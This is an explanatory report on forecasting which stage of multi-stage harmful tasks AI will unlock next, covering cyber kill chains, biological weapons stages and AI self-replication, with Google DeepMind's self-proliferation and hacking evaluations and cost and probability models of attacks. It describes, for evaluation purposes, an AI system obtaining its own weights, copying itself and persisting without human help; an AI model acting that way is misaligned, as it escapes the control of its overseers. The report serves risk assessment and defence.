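# Forecasting which step of a multi-stage harmful task AI will unlock next

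## Harmful tasks as chains of steps, and what it means to forecast the next one

Many of the worst harms people could do with AI involve long tasks. Someone who breaks into a company's network or tries to acquire a biological weapon has to succeed at several different things in turn, and failure at any of them usually ends the attempt. An attack chain is the ordered series of these stages, or steps, from first preparation to harm. The hardest stages have kept most attempts from succeeding. Forecasting in this field means predicting which of these hard stages AI will make much easier next, and when.

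AI companies need these forecasts to warn them before a model reaches a capability threshold, a set level of ability at which they have promised stronger protections. Network defenders and governments want to know which barrier to strengthen before AI can overcome it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* reports that international proposals for AI "red lines" list unauthorised self-replication, cyberattacks and help with producing weapons among the capabilities that require preventive safeguards. Each of these three involves its own chain of steps.

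### Three chains

The best-known chain comes from network defence. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a Lockheed Martin paper that drew on intrusions the company's response team saw between 2004 and 2010, took the "kill chain" of US military targeting doctrine and adapted it to computer networks. Their version has seven stages:

1. reconnaissance, the choice and study of a target
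2. weaponisation, the preparation of the malicious file
3. delivery of that file to the target
4. exploitation, when the intruder's code first runs
5. installation of a lasting foothold
6. command and control, a channel back to the intruder
7. actions on objectives, most often the theft of data

The paper focused on defense. If an intruder has to get through all seven stages, a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used the same seven stages to sort the ways attackers were already trying to use AI.

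Public assessments of biological weapons differ in how finely they divide the work. The coarsest divide it into planning, acquisition, laboratory production and use. A diagram in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, marks where planning turns into physical work. That point matters for any forecast about chatbots, because their advice can complete much of a plan but can contribute to the later stages only if a person carries them out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence published in February, reports that some specialists think novices still face serious obstacles in getting equipment and regulated materials and in carrying out complex procedures. Part of the difficulty is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. An October 2025 update to the report's 2025 edition noted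 that the help AI systems give varies by stage of weapons development.

In the third chain, the AI system is the actor. Autonomous replication means that a system obtains resources such as money and computing power, obtains its own weights (the file of numbers that make up the trained model), copies itself to other computers, and persists there without human help. A system can succeed at one stage and fail at the next, so *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication in language models, rates copying and persistence on separate scales. Forecasters also have less history to go on than in the other two cases, because there is no group of past attackers whose failures show which stage is hard.

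For all three chains, end-to-end success means completing every stage in one attempt, without human help unless otherwise stated. This is a much stricter standard than success at any single stage.

### The arithmetic of a chain

In an invented example, a chain has four stages, and an attacker who reaches each stage gets through it with probability 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.6, respectively. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing the whole chain is the product of the four probabilities, 0.027, or 2.7%. The table gives the result of improving one stage at a time.

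| Change | Stage rates | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.027 |
| Second stage rises to 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.049 |
| Third stage rises to 0.5 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.135 |
| Third stage rises to 0.9 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.243 |

The second and third rows each add 0.4 to one stage. Adding it to the second stage nearly doubles the total, while adding it to the third multiplies the total by five. The product grows in proportion to each factor, and the lowest factor has the most room to grow. Perfecting the first stage could raise the total by a ninth at most, while perfecting the third could raise it tenfold. The third stage is therefore the bottleneck, meaning the stage that most limits how often, or by how many people, the whole chain can be completed. In the last row, the second stage has the lowest rate and becomes the bottleneck, so the next large gain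 has to come from there.

Forecasting what AI will unlock next therefore means predicting both which stage currently holds the chain back and which stage AI will improve soonest. These can be different stages. If AI first improves a stage that isn't holding the chain back, a test of that stage will show real progress, but attackers will remain almost as limited as before.

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used a more elaborate chain to ask who would be behind a biological attack. They assumed that an actor's chance of passing each step rises along an S-shaped curve with the actor's power, meaning resources and skill, and that a few actors are very powerful while most are weak. Under those assumptions, the most likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. With fewer steps, a weak actor can quickly become the more likely perpetrator.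 Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a strong actor passes each step with probability 0.9 and a weak one with probability 0.3, and that there are twenty weak actors for every strong one. Over four steps, the expected number of successes is 0.66 for the strong actor and 0.16 for the twenty weak ones combined. Over two steps, the figures are 0.81 and 1.8. Sandberg and Nelson also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest step is the main limit on what actors can do.

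People have drawn opposite conclusions from models of this kind. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which concerns an AI model for designing proteins, describes a disagreement with Peppin and colleagues. According to the paper, they hold that biological AI tools add meaningfully to real-world risk only if they affect the chain as a whole. The paper cites Sandberg and Nelson to argue that easing several steps is enough, because it effectively shortens the chain. The paper is right that partial help raises the total risk, but whether the increase is large depends on whether the eased steps include the bottleneck, which can't be determined by counting them.

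*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies the same structure to one narrow scenario, an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group. It estimates a rate for each stage, starting from how many people have relevant training. If AI raised the share of science graduates able to do the laboratory work by ten percentage points and could also help produce satisfactory attack plans, the estimated yearly probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% without further mitigations. Six subject specialists and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate prediction) reviewed the model, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. The uncertainty is far larger than the effect, since Righetti's 90% range for the starting figure alone runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, a seventyfold spread, while the estimated increase is sevenfold.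 The model is more useful for showing which assumption most affects the estimate than for providing the estimate itself.

### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Multiplying the success rates of the stages assumes that the stages are independent, and they seldom are. An attacker skilled enough to pass one hard stage is more likely than average to pass the next. Suppose each of four stages, on its own, would stop half of all attackers. If the stages are independent, about 6% of attackers complete the chain. If the same half would pass every stage, 50% complete it, though each stage on its own would still stop half of all attackers. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) deal with this by asking experts for conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of success at each step given success at the one before. These can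 be multiplied even when the steps are linked, but the experts have the difficult task of picturing the kind of attacker who has already come that far.

A chain also makes the route look more fixed than it is. Attackers can bypass some stages and pay somebody else to do others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that underground markets already sell ready-made AI tools and AI-generated ransomware to buyers who could not have built them. When either of two independent routes is enough to complete a stage, Murray and colleagues add the two probabilities and subtract their product. If a second route with a success rate of 0.3 becomes available for the hypothetical third stage, that stage's success rate rises from 0.1 to 0.37, and the whole chain's rises from 0.027 to about 0.1. A forecaster who tracked only how well AI performed the original task would miss this change, because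 nobody has become better at that task.

Retries raise the chance of success. An attacker with a 0.027 chance per attempt who makes 50 independent attempts succeeds at least once about 75% of the time, since 1 − 0.973⁵⁰ ≈ 0.75. If an attacker can freely retry just the third stage, ten tries raise its effective success rate from 0.1 to 0.65, and it stops being the bottleneck without any gain in skill. A low success rate per attempt is therefore a strong barrier only where each failure uses up scarce materials or time.

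How much retries help also depends on whether defenders learn from them. Hutchins and colleagues regarded repetition as a liability for the intruder, because every attempt gives the defender something to recognise next time. In their example, a single campaign makes three attempts over seven months, and by the third the defenders can detect and block every stage from weaponisation through to command and control. Such attempts are not independent, and each can be less likely to succeed than the last. The 75% figure is therefore a better fit for an attacker who spreads 50 attempts over 50 organisations that do not share information than for one who attacks the same network 50 times.

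### From easier steps to more attacks

The product gives the chance that an attempt succeeds. How many attacks take place is a further question, and the Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Attack Chain Analyses* approach it by asking what holds the present number down. If criminals carry out 1,000 attacks of some kind each week, why not 2,000? The institute's answer is that something must be damping the rate, and it distinguishes two sorts of damper. A rate-limiting step is one with steeply decreasing returns, where each further attack is harder to mount than the last, for instance because suitable victims are running out. A thermostatic effect is a reaction to the volume of attacks, such as prosecution, retaliation or better security. From this the institute concludes that an advance in AI will raise the rate of attacks significantly if it meets three conditions:

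- it helps with every rate-limiting step
- no important thermostatic effect is in play
- it does not help defenders to the same degree

In the product model, improving any stage improves the total. The Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* makes a stronger claim about partial help, in which a step can act more like a limit on the number of attacks. Suppose a gang can find 1,000 suitable targets a week and launder the proceeds of 1,000 attacks. If AI doubles the number of targets, the gang still carries out 1,000 attacks, because it can't launder the proceeds of any more. The paper describes this as the cost shifting to other steps, and adds that automating a step that was already cheap will do little. One member of its expert panel said that state-backed attackers on infrastructure are generally short of intelligence about their targets, and that technical skill limits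 them less than it limits ransomware groups. An AI capability that matters a great deal to a criminal gang could therefore hardly matter to a government.

The predictions differ by type of attack. The institute expects little growth in the crudest attacks that knock websites offline with floods of traffic, because these are limited by the supply of easily hijacked machines and of profitable, unprotected victims, and AI strongly affects neither. It counts five current bottlenecks in targeted phishing (deceptive messages written for a particular recipient), from finding targets to locating valuable data. Some attacks skip several of these. For example, a fraud that only needs one person to transfer money doesn't require moving through a network, so AI has fewer steps to ease, and the institute expects broad campaigns of this type to grow once AI agents can hold a conversation with the victim.

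In *AI and Cybersecurity*, the institute describes the argument as part of an early, partial draft, and the bottleneck ratings are judgements made with expert advice rather than measurements. The draft presents the three conditions as sufficient for a significant rise in attacks. Reading them as necessary goes slightly beyond the text, which also allows that AI could do harm by improving the quality of attacks without adding to their number, or by equipping new attackers who do not fear retaliation. The condition about defenders is the hardest to judge, because defenders are not one group. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that organisations with little investment in security have relied on being unattractive targets, and that AI will expose them to more attackers, more often. A tool that helps a large bank as much as it helps the bank's attackers may do nothing for a small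 firm that never installs it. Despite these doubts, the argument's warning still holds that even good evidence about one step is a poor guide to the number of attacks.

### What it means for a step to have fallen

A forecast that AI will "unlock" a stage by some date can mean three things, which may happen years apart. The weakest is that a model completes the stage once in a test. A stronger one is that a model completes it reliably, on most attempts and under varied conditions. The third is that real attackers use AI to complete the stage.

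The gap between succeeding once and succeeding reliably widens with the length of the chain. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute used a simulated network attack with 32 steps. A model that completed each step 95% of the time, independently, would finish the whole chain only about one time in five. Success also may not carry over from one set of conditions to another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI system that placed in the top 3% of a high-school-level hacking competition but solved none of the problems in a professional one. It also cautions that results from tests in which a model can read a program's source code do not reliably transfer to settings where an attacker cannot see the code.

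Attackers may start using a model before it is reliable or long afterwards. An unreliable model can still help an attacker who can easily retry or correct its mistakes by hand, while attackers content with their existing methods may be slow to adopt a reliable one. Evidence of use also does not show that AI made the difference. Rodriguez and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 real instances of AI involvement in cyber incidents, yet concluded from tests of a model available in early 2025 that AI mainly added speed and scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups were using AI, but could not establish whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks, because better detection or some unrelated cause could explain the same figures.

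### Four kinds of evidence

Step-by-step tests, also called task-decomposition evaluations, split a harmful task into parts and score an AI model on each. They provide the most direct evidence about a single stage, but they stop being useful once models pass every part. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology benchmark tasks are no longer informative and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks that remain.

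Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with resources they already have, such as the internet. An uplift study measures it by comparing people who have the AI with people who do not. In biology, researchers tend to use harmless substitutes because the real tasks are dangerous and legally restricted, so it is unclear how well the results carry over.

Capability trends are extrapolated from the scores of successive models. One common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured in hours of a human expert's work. A trend can suggest when models will complete longer tasks in general, but it doesn't directly show whether they will be able to complete a particular stage.

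In expert forecasts, specialists or practised forecasters assign probabilities and dates to future events. These forecasts can cover stages that nobody may lawfully test, but outsiders can score them afterwards only if the question was worded from the start to show which sense of "fallen" applied.

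## Google DeepMind's 2024 tests of how much human help each step needed

Google's report on its first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), described their dangerous abilities in words. The models could solve entry-level hacking exercises but struggled with those that needed longer exploration and planning. AI agents built on them were not close to succeeding at most tasks related to acquiring resources and self-improvement. "Not close" is of little use to a forecaster because it could describe a model that needs one hint or one that needs a thousand.

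In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested the Gemini 1.0 models in four areas: persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (their term for autonomous replication), and self-reasoning (a model's ability to reason about itself and change its own settings). To estimate how far the models were from succeeding at tasks they could not complete, the researchers measured how much human help they would have needed.

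### Measuring help in bits

The simplest way to test an agent is to run a whole task repeatedly and count the successes. When no run succeeded, Phuong and colleagues split the task into milestones, each marking the end of one stage, and started the agent at each stage as if it had already completed the earlier ones. Suppose an agent has to organise a conference by finding a venue, booking it and sending invitations. If it never finds a venue, the testers can't learn from full runs whether it could send the invitations. With milestones, they can test that stage by starting the agent with a venue already booked.

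If the agent failed a milestone as well, an expert helped it. Before each move, the agent proposed several actions, and the researchers ranked them by the probability the model gave them. The expert chose the highest-ranked one that would make progress, and the agent continued from there. If none would help, the researchers used a solution written by a person and measured the probability the model gave it.

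The researchers measured this help in bits. A bit is the information in one answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Choosing one of eight equally likely options takes three bits, because each answer halves the list and three answers leave one option. The model's proposals are not equally likely to be good, so a choice further down the list counts as more help. Choosing the proposal in position *i* counts as log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits. The formula assumes that position *i* has probability 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), and these probabilities add up to one over an endless list.

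| Position of the chosen action | Assumed probability | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1/2 | 1.0 |
| 2nd | 1/6 | 2.6 |
| 4th | 1/20 | 4.3 |
| 8th | 1/72 | 6.2 |

The bits of help from each move are added together. If the expert chooses the first, second and eighth proposals over three moves, the agent has received about 9.8 bits of help.

### What a pass rate of zero leaves out

Suppose two models each fail a stage in ten runs out of ten. One always ranks a workable action second, while the other never proposes anything useful. Both have a pass rate of zero, but the first needs a few bits of help per move and the second needs a written solution. If the second model improved until it matched the first, its pass rate would still be zero, so a forecaster would see no progress until it suddenly passed the stage. In a July 2024 talk, *Dangerous Capability Evals*, the paper's lead author,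 Phuong (2024), said the team hoped to plot the help needed over time and predict when a model would pass.

Ten failures are also weak evidence that success is rare. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would fail ten times in a row about 3% of the time. Splitting a task into milestones can give a much lower upper limit on the success rate. One self-proliferation task, implementing a machine-learning paper from scratch, had four milestones, and Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. From those forty failures per model, Phuong and colleagues put the chance of completing the whole task in one trial below 1 in 2,700, with 97.5% probability. Without milestones, they would have needed about 10,000 failures in a row to support a limit that low.

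The tighter limit holds only if the stages are independent, and test runs that all fail can't confirm that they are. If some hidden condition made an agent succeed at every stage in one session out of twenty, its true chance of completing the chain would be 1 in 20, yet there would still be about a 13% chance that forty separate test runs all failed.

The same forty failures are even weaker evidence about an agent that can keep trying. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed them to find how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%. They counted each try at a single milestone as one attempt and worked at 97.5% confidence. The limit is 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps the milestones it has already passed. Both figures assume that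 the agent does no better in real use than it did from the prepared starting points, and the tests provide no way to check this.

### The results

The hacking tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent breaks into a simulated server to retrieve hidden information. Google used three sets, which its report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) later rated as suitable for a college student, a graduate student and an experienced security professional. The easy set came from a public collection, the medium set from Google DeepMind and the hard set from Hack the Box, a training platform. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on its open-weight models, gives comparable counts for the early models. The table adds the scores from the following year.

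| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 28/76 | 3/13 | 0/13 | *Gemma 2* |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62/76 | 4/13 | 0/13 | *Gemma 2* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74/76 | 11/13 | 1/13 | *Gemini 2.5* |

Scores improved on the easier sets first. Gemini 1.5 Pro more than doubled its predecessor's score on the easy set but solved only one more challenge on the medium set. In the next published comparison, the score on the medium set rose from 31% to 85%. The medium and hard sets alone would have shown almost no progress in 2024, just before this large jump.

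No early model completed any of the ten self-proliferation tasks from start to finish. These tasks covered abilities an agent might need to keep itself running, such as setting up accounts, running a language model on a rented server, raising money and doing machine-learning work. The partial scores in *Gemma 2* show differences that the number of completed tasks does not.

| Model | Tasks completed | Tasks with every milestone passed separately | Milestones passed | Bits of help for all tasks |
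|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0/10 | 1/10 | 16/45 | 13,026 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0/10 | 1/10 | 22/45 | 12,462 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0/10 | 2/10 | 25/45 | 11,046 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro could pass every stage of two tasks when testers set up each stage for it, but it never completed either task in a single run. This is expected, because completing a task requires passing every stage in the same run. If a task had three stages and the model had a 30% chance of passing each, ten runs per stage would very probably include a success at every stage, but the model would complete the whole task less than 3% of the time.

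The milestone counts and the bits also measure different things. Gemma 2 passed six more milestones than Gemini 1.0 Ultra and needed 564 fewer bits. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed three more than Gemma 2 but needed 1,416 fewer bits. Milestone counts weight every stage equally, whereas the bits give most weight to the stages where a model is furthest from a workable answer, which are the ones that matter for forecasting bottlenecks.

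The models needed less help with routine online steps than with sustained technical work. Listwan (2024), in *Benchmarks of Progress vs Benchmarks of Peril*, an account of the paper, notes that the Gemini 1.0 models could create accounts and digital wallets and navigate websites, but failed at every milestone when implementing a research paper. Even the routine work was unreliable, since Gemma 2 could not complete the easiest task, installing a Bitcoin wallet.

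The help needed fell by 1,980 bits between Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Phuong put two or three months apart. If it kept falling at that rate, it would reach zero after another 11 to 17 months. If it instead fell by the same 15% with each new model, it would still be above 4,000 bits six models later. Two measurements aren't enough to tell which pattern is right. The method was designed to produce a trend line, but the public has only the first few points. Google did not include self-proliferation among the areas in its main safety results for Gemini 2.5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

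### What the forecasters expected

Google DeepMind also hired eight professional forecasters to estimate when AI would pass its tests. Their combined forecasts gave a range of dates for each question, marked at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Listwan reads these dates from the paper's charts:

- For an AI system solving all of the "Google DeepMind CTF challenges" (capture-the-flag challenges), the forecast passed 50% by the end of 2025.
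- For solving half of the self-proliferation tasks, it also passed 50% by the end of 2025, and it passed 75% before the end of 2026.
- For the remaining self-proliferation tasks, the expected dates ran from 2026 to 2029.

These were bold forecasts for models that had completed none of the self-proliferation tasks and 3 of the 13 medium hacking challenges. The hacking forecasts look roughly right if the question referred to the challenges Google DeepMind had written itself, because by mid-2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved 11 of those 13 and Google considered the set largely saturated. If the question included the Hack the Box challenges, the forecasts were much too early, because Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only one of those.

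Google's published scores can't settle the question, because it asked about any AI system and Google reported only its own models. Google also stopped using the tests before the end of 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that they added little to a newer set of challenges. A forecast that AI will pass a test by a certain date can be checked only if someone keeps running the test until then.

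The scoring rule may make the later results look stronger than they are in practice. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would have a 96% chance of solving a challenge at least once in 30 attempts. Solving 11 of the 13 medium challenges therefore doesn't mean the model could solve them reliably. According to the same report, the model still could not consistently complete roughly half of the medium and hard challenges across Google's cybersecurity tests.

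The newer challenges cover more of an attack, and their results show a similar gap between single skills and complete attacks. One set, which follows the framework of Rodriguez and colleagues, tests individual skills that tend to be bottlenecks. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of its 12 hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 in November 2025. Google DeepMind then gave Gemini 3 Pro 13 harder challenges that simulate complete attacks with several stages, and it completed none. These challenges differ from the 2024 ones, so they can't be used to score the forecasts. But they show that models can quickly come to solve nearly all of a set of single-skill tests while still failing to complete any full attack. The UK AI Security Institute went on to test complete attacks on simulated networks in 2026.

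The self-proliferation forecasts are even harder to check. Without later scores on the original tasks, the closest substitutes are benchmarks such as RepliBench. RepliBench divides autonomous replication into different parts, so its results can't show whether a model would have passed five of Google DeepMind's ten tasks.

In the July 2024 talk, Phuong described a different kind of forecast, from an exercise in late 2023. Superforecasters had predicted that leading models would reach some of Google DeepMind's critical capability levels, its capability thresholds, in 2025 or 2027. Google concluded that neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor Gemini 3 Pro had reached any of these levels, although both had passed an earlier warning mark for help with cyberattacks. This is some evidence against the 2025 dates. But the definitions changed after the forecasts, and forecasters in 2023 could not have known which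 wording would apply. In mid-2025 the threshold for help with cyberattacks required at least tenfold cost savings, and by November it required enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

Forecasters in a separate survey about AI progress in 2025 erred in the other direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that their median forecast for Cybench, another hacking benchmark, was 20 percentage points too low. Based on the reasons some respondents gave, the author guesses that they did not extend the existing trend and overestimated how reluctant companies would be to report high scores. Overestimating that reluctance would distort a forecast even if the forecaster understood the technology perfectly.

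### Few tasks, one family of models and the effect of effort

The tests were so small that each challenge in a set of 13 was worth almost eight percentage points. Phuong acknowledged in the talk that capture-the-flag challenges are toy examples, designed mainly for entertainment and training, and that the link between the tests and real threats was "very rough". In her view, the tests were well below the level that would justify drastic action, and the field lacked harder ones. Failing them was more informative than passing them, because a model that can't solve a training exercise is unlikely to carry out a real attack alone, while one that can may still fail.

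Phuong and colleagues presented the work as a pilot on one company's models and reported early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. This confirms rapid progress in hacking, but because the tasks were different, it doesn't confirm the order in which models solved Google DeepMind's challenges.

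A total in bits can't be converted into a chance of success. Under expert guidance, each choice adds at least one bit, so a task with a hundred trivial moves totals at least a hundred bits even if the model would nearly always complete it alone. A shorter and much harder task could have the same total. When the bits are calculated from an expert's written solution, a model that would solve a stage in its own way still scores poorly if it assigns a low probability to the expert's exact wording. The figure of 13,026 bits is best read as a rough comparison between models on the same tasks, and is most useful where the researchers measured both models in the same way.

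Milestones can make a model look weaker than it is, because they describe only one route to the goal. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Højmark and colleagues that estimates based on milestones can understate the success rate of complete runs. Phuong and colleagues had this problem with one of their tasks, for which they found it hard to define milestones. Gemini 3 Pro later solved 11 hard challenges, two of them through shortcuts that the designers had not intended. Google DeepMind's experts counted both as solved because they judged that the model could probably have managed the intended route.

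Elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the best performance from a model, may matter most for forecasting. Phuong said that scores on most of the tests rose by about 20% between Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and that a few weeks of work to improve the results added roughly another 30%. By that account, the testers' effort raised scores at least as much as a new model did. Someone comparing two published results could easily mistake better testing for a better model, or conclude that AI is far from completing a stage when nobody has yet tried hard to get a model through it.

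## Two models of where AI changes a cyberattack, by cost and by probability

The bits of help in Google DeepMind's 2024 tests measure how far a model is from completing a stage, not how much an attacker would gain if it did. In 2025, two groups tried to estimate that gain for cyberattacks, stage by stage. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimated what each stage costs an attacker, so they could ask how much of that cost AI removes. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, and its co-authors estimated the chance that an attacker gets through each stage and how much AI raises it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises AI companies to do similar groundwork by mapping out misuse scenarios and identifying the bottlenecks where AI could help attackers.

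### Pricing the stages of an attack

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of AI in cyberattacks is a sharp fall in their cost. Some stages have taken months of expert labour, which has limited complex attacks to well-funded groups. If AI does much of that labour, more people can afford to attack. To track the change, the researchers proposed following the cost of a basket of typical attacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by following the price of a basket of household goods.

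They first chose the basket, drawing on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and on incident data from Google's Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The records include attempts whether or not they succeeded, and some involve only background research on an organisation. The team kept seven attack types that were common, caused serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI, including phishing, malware and attacks through previously unknown software flaws.

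The team next looked for costly stages, starting with a list of bottlenecks drawn from Mandiant's reconstructions of past breaches. To check the list, they selected thirteen severe attacks from 2010 onwards, such as the WannaCry ransomware outbreak of 2017 and the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, and recruited ten offensive security experts from Google. Each expert took two attacks and estimated how many days of work and how much money a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each stage without AI. The team converted the days into dollars at $500,000 a year and defined a bottleneck as any stage that made up at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

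| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

The largest dollar figure in the table, the $525,000 average cost of actions on objectives, comes almost entirely from one attack, SolarWinds. Without it, the average falls to $16,500 and that stage's share of the total falls to 11%.

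A breakthrough at one stage looks less dramatic in the cost model because the stages' costs add, whereas their probabilities of success multiply. If AI made weaponisation free, an attack would still cost about 64% as much as before, going by the average shares. Making the three most expensive stages free would cut the total by a factor of about 3.6, far short of the tenfold saving in Google's mid-2025 threshold for help with cyberattacks. In the product model, perfecting the worst stage of the four-stage example raised the chance of success tenfold. Bottlenecks move in both models. With weaponisation free, reconnaissance would rise from 19% of the cost to about 30% of what remained.

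The experts estimated costs for a skilled professional who already had a detailed account of what the original attackers did at each stage. They priced only attacks that had succeeded, so the estimates leave out what other groups spent on failures. A less skilled attacker might be unable to complete a stage at any price, even if a Google expert could do it cheaply. AI could matter most to that attacker at stages where the survey shows little cost to save.

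### Fifty challenges and a missing price

The third part of the method tests AI on the costly stages. Rodriguez and colleagues obtained 50 challenges from Pattern Labs, a company that builds security tests for AI. The challenges were not public, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. They covered finding and exploiting flaws, avoiding detection, and attacking simulated networks. The team tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's smaller, faster models, and allowed it 30 commands per challenge. The model solved 11 of the 50 challenges.

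| Difficulty | Solved |
|---|---|
| Trivial | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | 4 of 8 |
| Medium | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | 1 of 12 |

The success rate was 40% for avoiding detection and attribution, 30% for developing malware, 11% for gathering information and 6% for exploiting flaws. These differences are weak evidence about which stage AI would make easier first. The 6% rate was 6.25% before rounding, which equals one success in sixteen, so one more success could have doubled it. Rodriguez and colleagues also suggest that the format of the evasion challenges may have made them easier for the model.

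The final part was meant to turn such results into a score for how far AI lowers the cost of an attack. The score would depend on how long the AI takes, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs and how easily it can repeat the task against other targets. The paper reports solve rates and a shaded chart of potential savings by stage, but gives no figure for how much cheaper Gemini would have made any of the attacks. A forecaster can learn which stages are expensive and which skills the model had, but not whether solving four of 28 medium challenges would save an attacker 1% or 30%.

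### What happened to the two conclusions

The first conclusion, that AI mainly gave attackers speed and scale rather than breakthrough capabilities, was reasonable for a model that failed 39 of 50 challenges, but it soon became outdated as a description of what models can do. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and restricted it to a few large technology companies. A bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements reports similar scores on the institute's expert-level tasks, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was released weeks later. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports that Anthropic's own tests and independent ones both point to significant advances in finding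 flaws, turning them into working attacks and automating attacks.

It also became harder to distinguish speed from new capability. According to CSIS's *Who Pays?*, Anthropic reported that large technology companies using Mythos found previously unknown flaws five to ten times faster than before, and more than 10,000 of them within a month. This is a gain in speed, but by Rodriguez and colleagues' own cost argument, a large enough gain in speed is also a gain in capability for anyone who previously couldn't afford the work. If a stage that once took a specialist ten months now takes one month, a group that could never have paid for ten months may be able to attempt it for the first time.

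Some sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes their point that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. That makes Mythos look less exceptional, but it also supports the view that models in general had improved well beyond their early 2025 level. A better objection is that the companies in Anthropic's figures were looking for flaws in order to fix them. Their results show that a formerly expensive stage became much cheaper for those with access, but are little evidence of how many attackers benefited.

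The second conclusion, that evaluators had concentrated on exploiting flaws and neglected reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (keeping a foothold after getting in), has held up better. The UK AI Security Institute has since partly filled this gap with a simulated attack that runs from reconnaissance to the takeover of a whole network. Evasion remains harder to test, because a simulation with nobody monitoring the network can't show whether an attacker would be noticed. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, published in November, reports that models have independently carried out multistep attacks in simulated networks without active defences, but cannot yet complete the entire process on their own against well-defended targets.

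### From a benchmark score to yearly damage

SaferAI's approach starts from the harm and works backwards. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method, and Murray and colleagues apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. For each kind, the expected damage in a year is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from each success. In symbols:

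R = N × A × P × D

Harm can rise fivefold through four changes that would each look modest in a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $500,000. That makes 40 successful attacks and $20 million in damage a year. If AI raises all four factors by half, the damage rises to about $101 million, because 1.5⁴ is about 5.

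The chance of success, P, is itself a product over the stages. If s₁ to sₙ stand for success at each stage and B for the AI's benchmark score, then:

P = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

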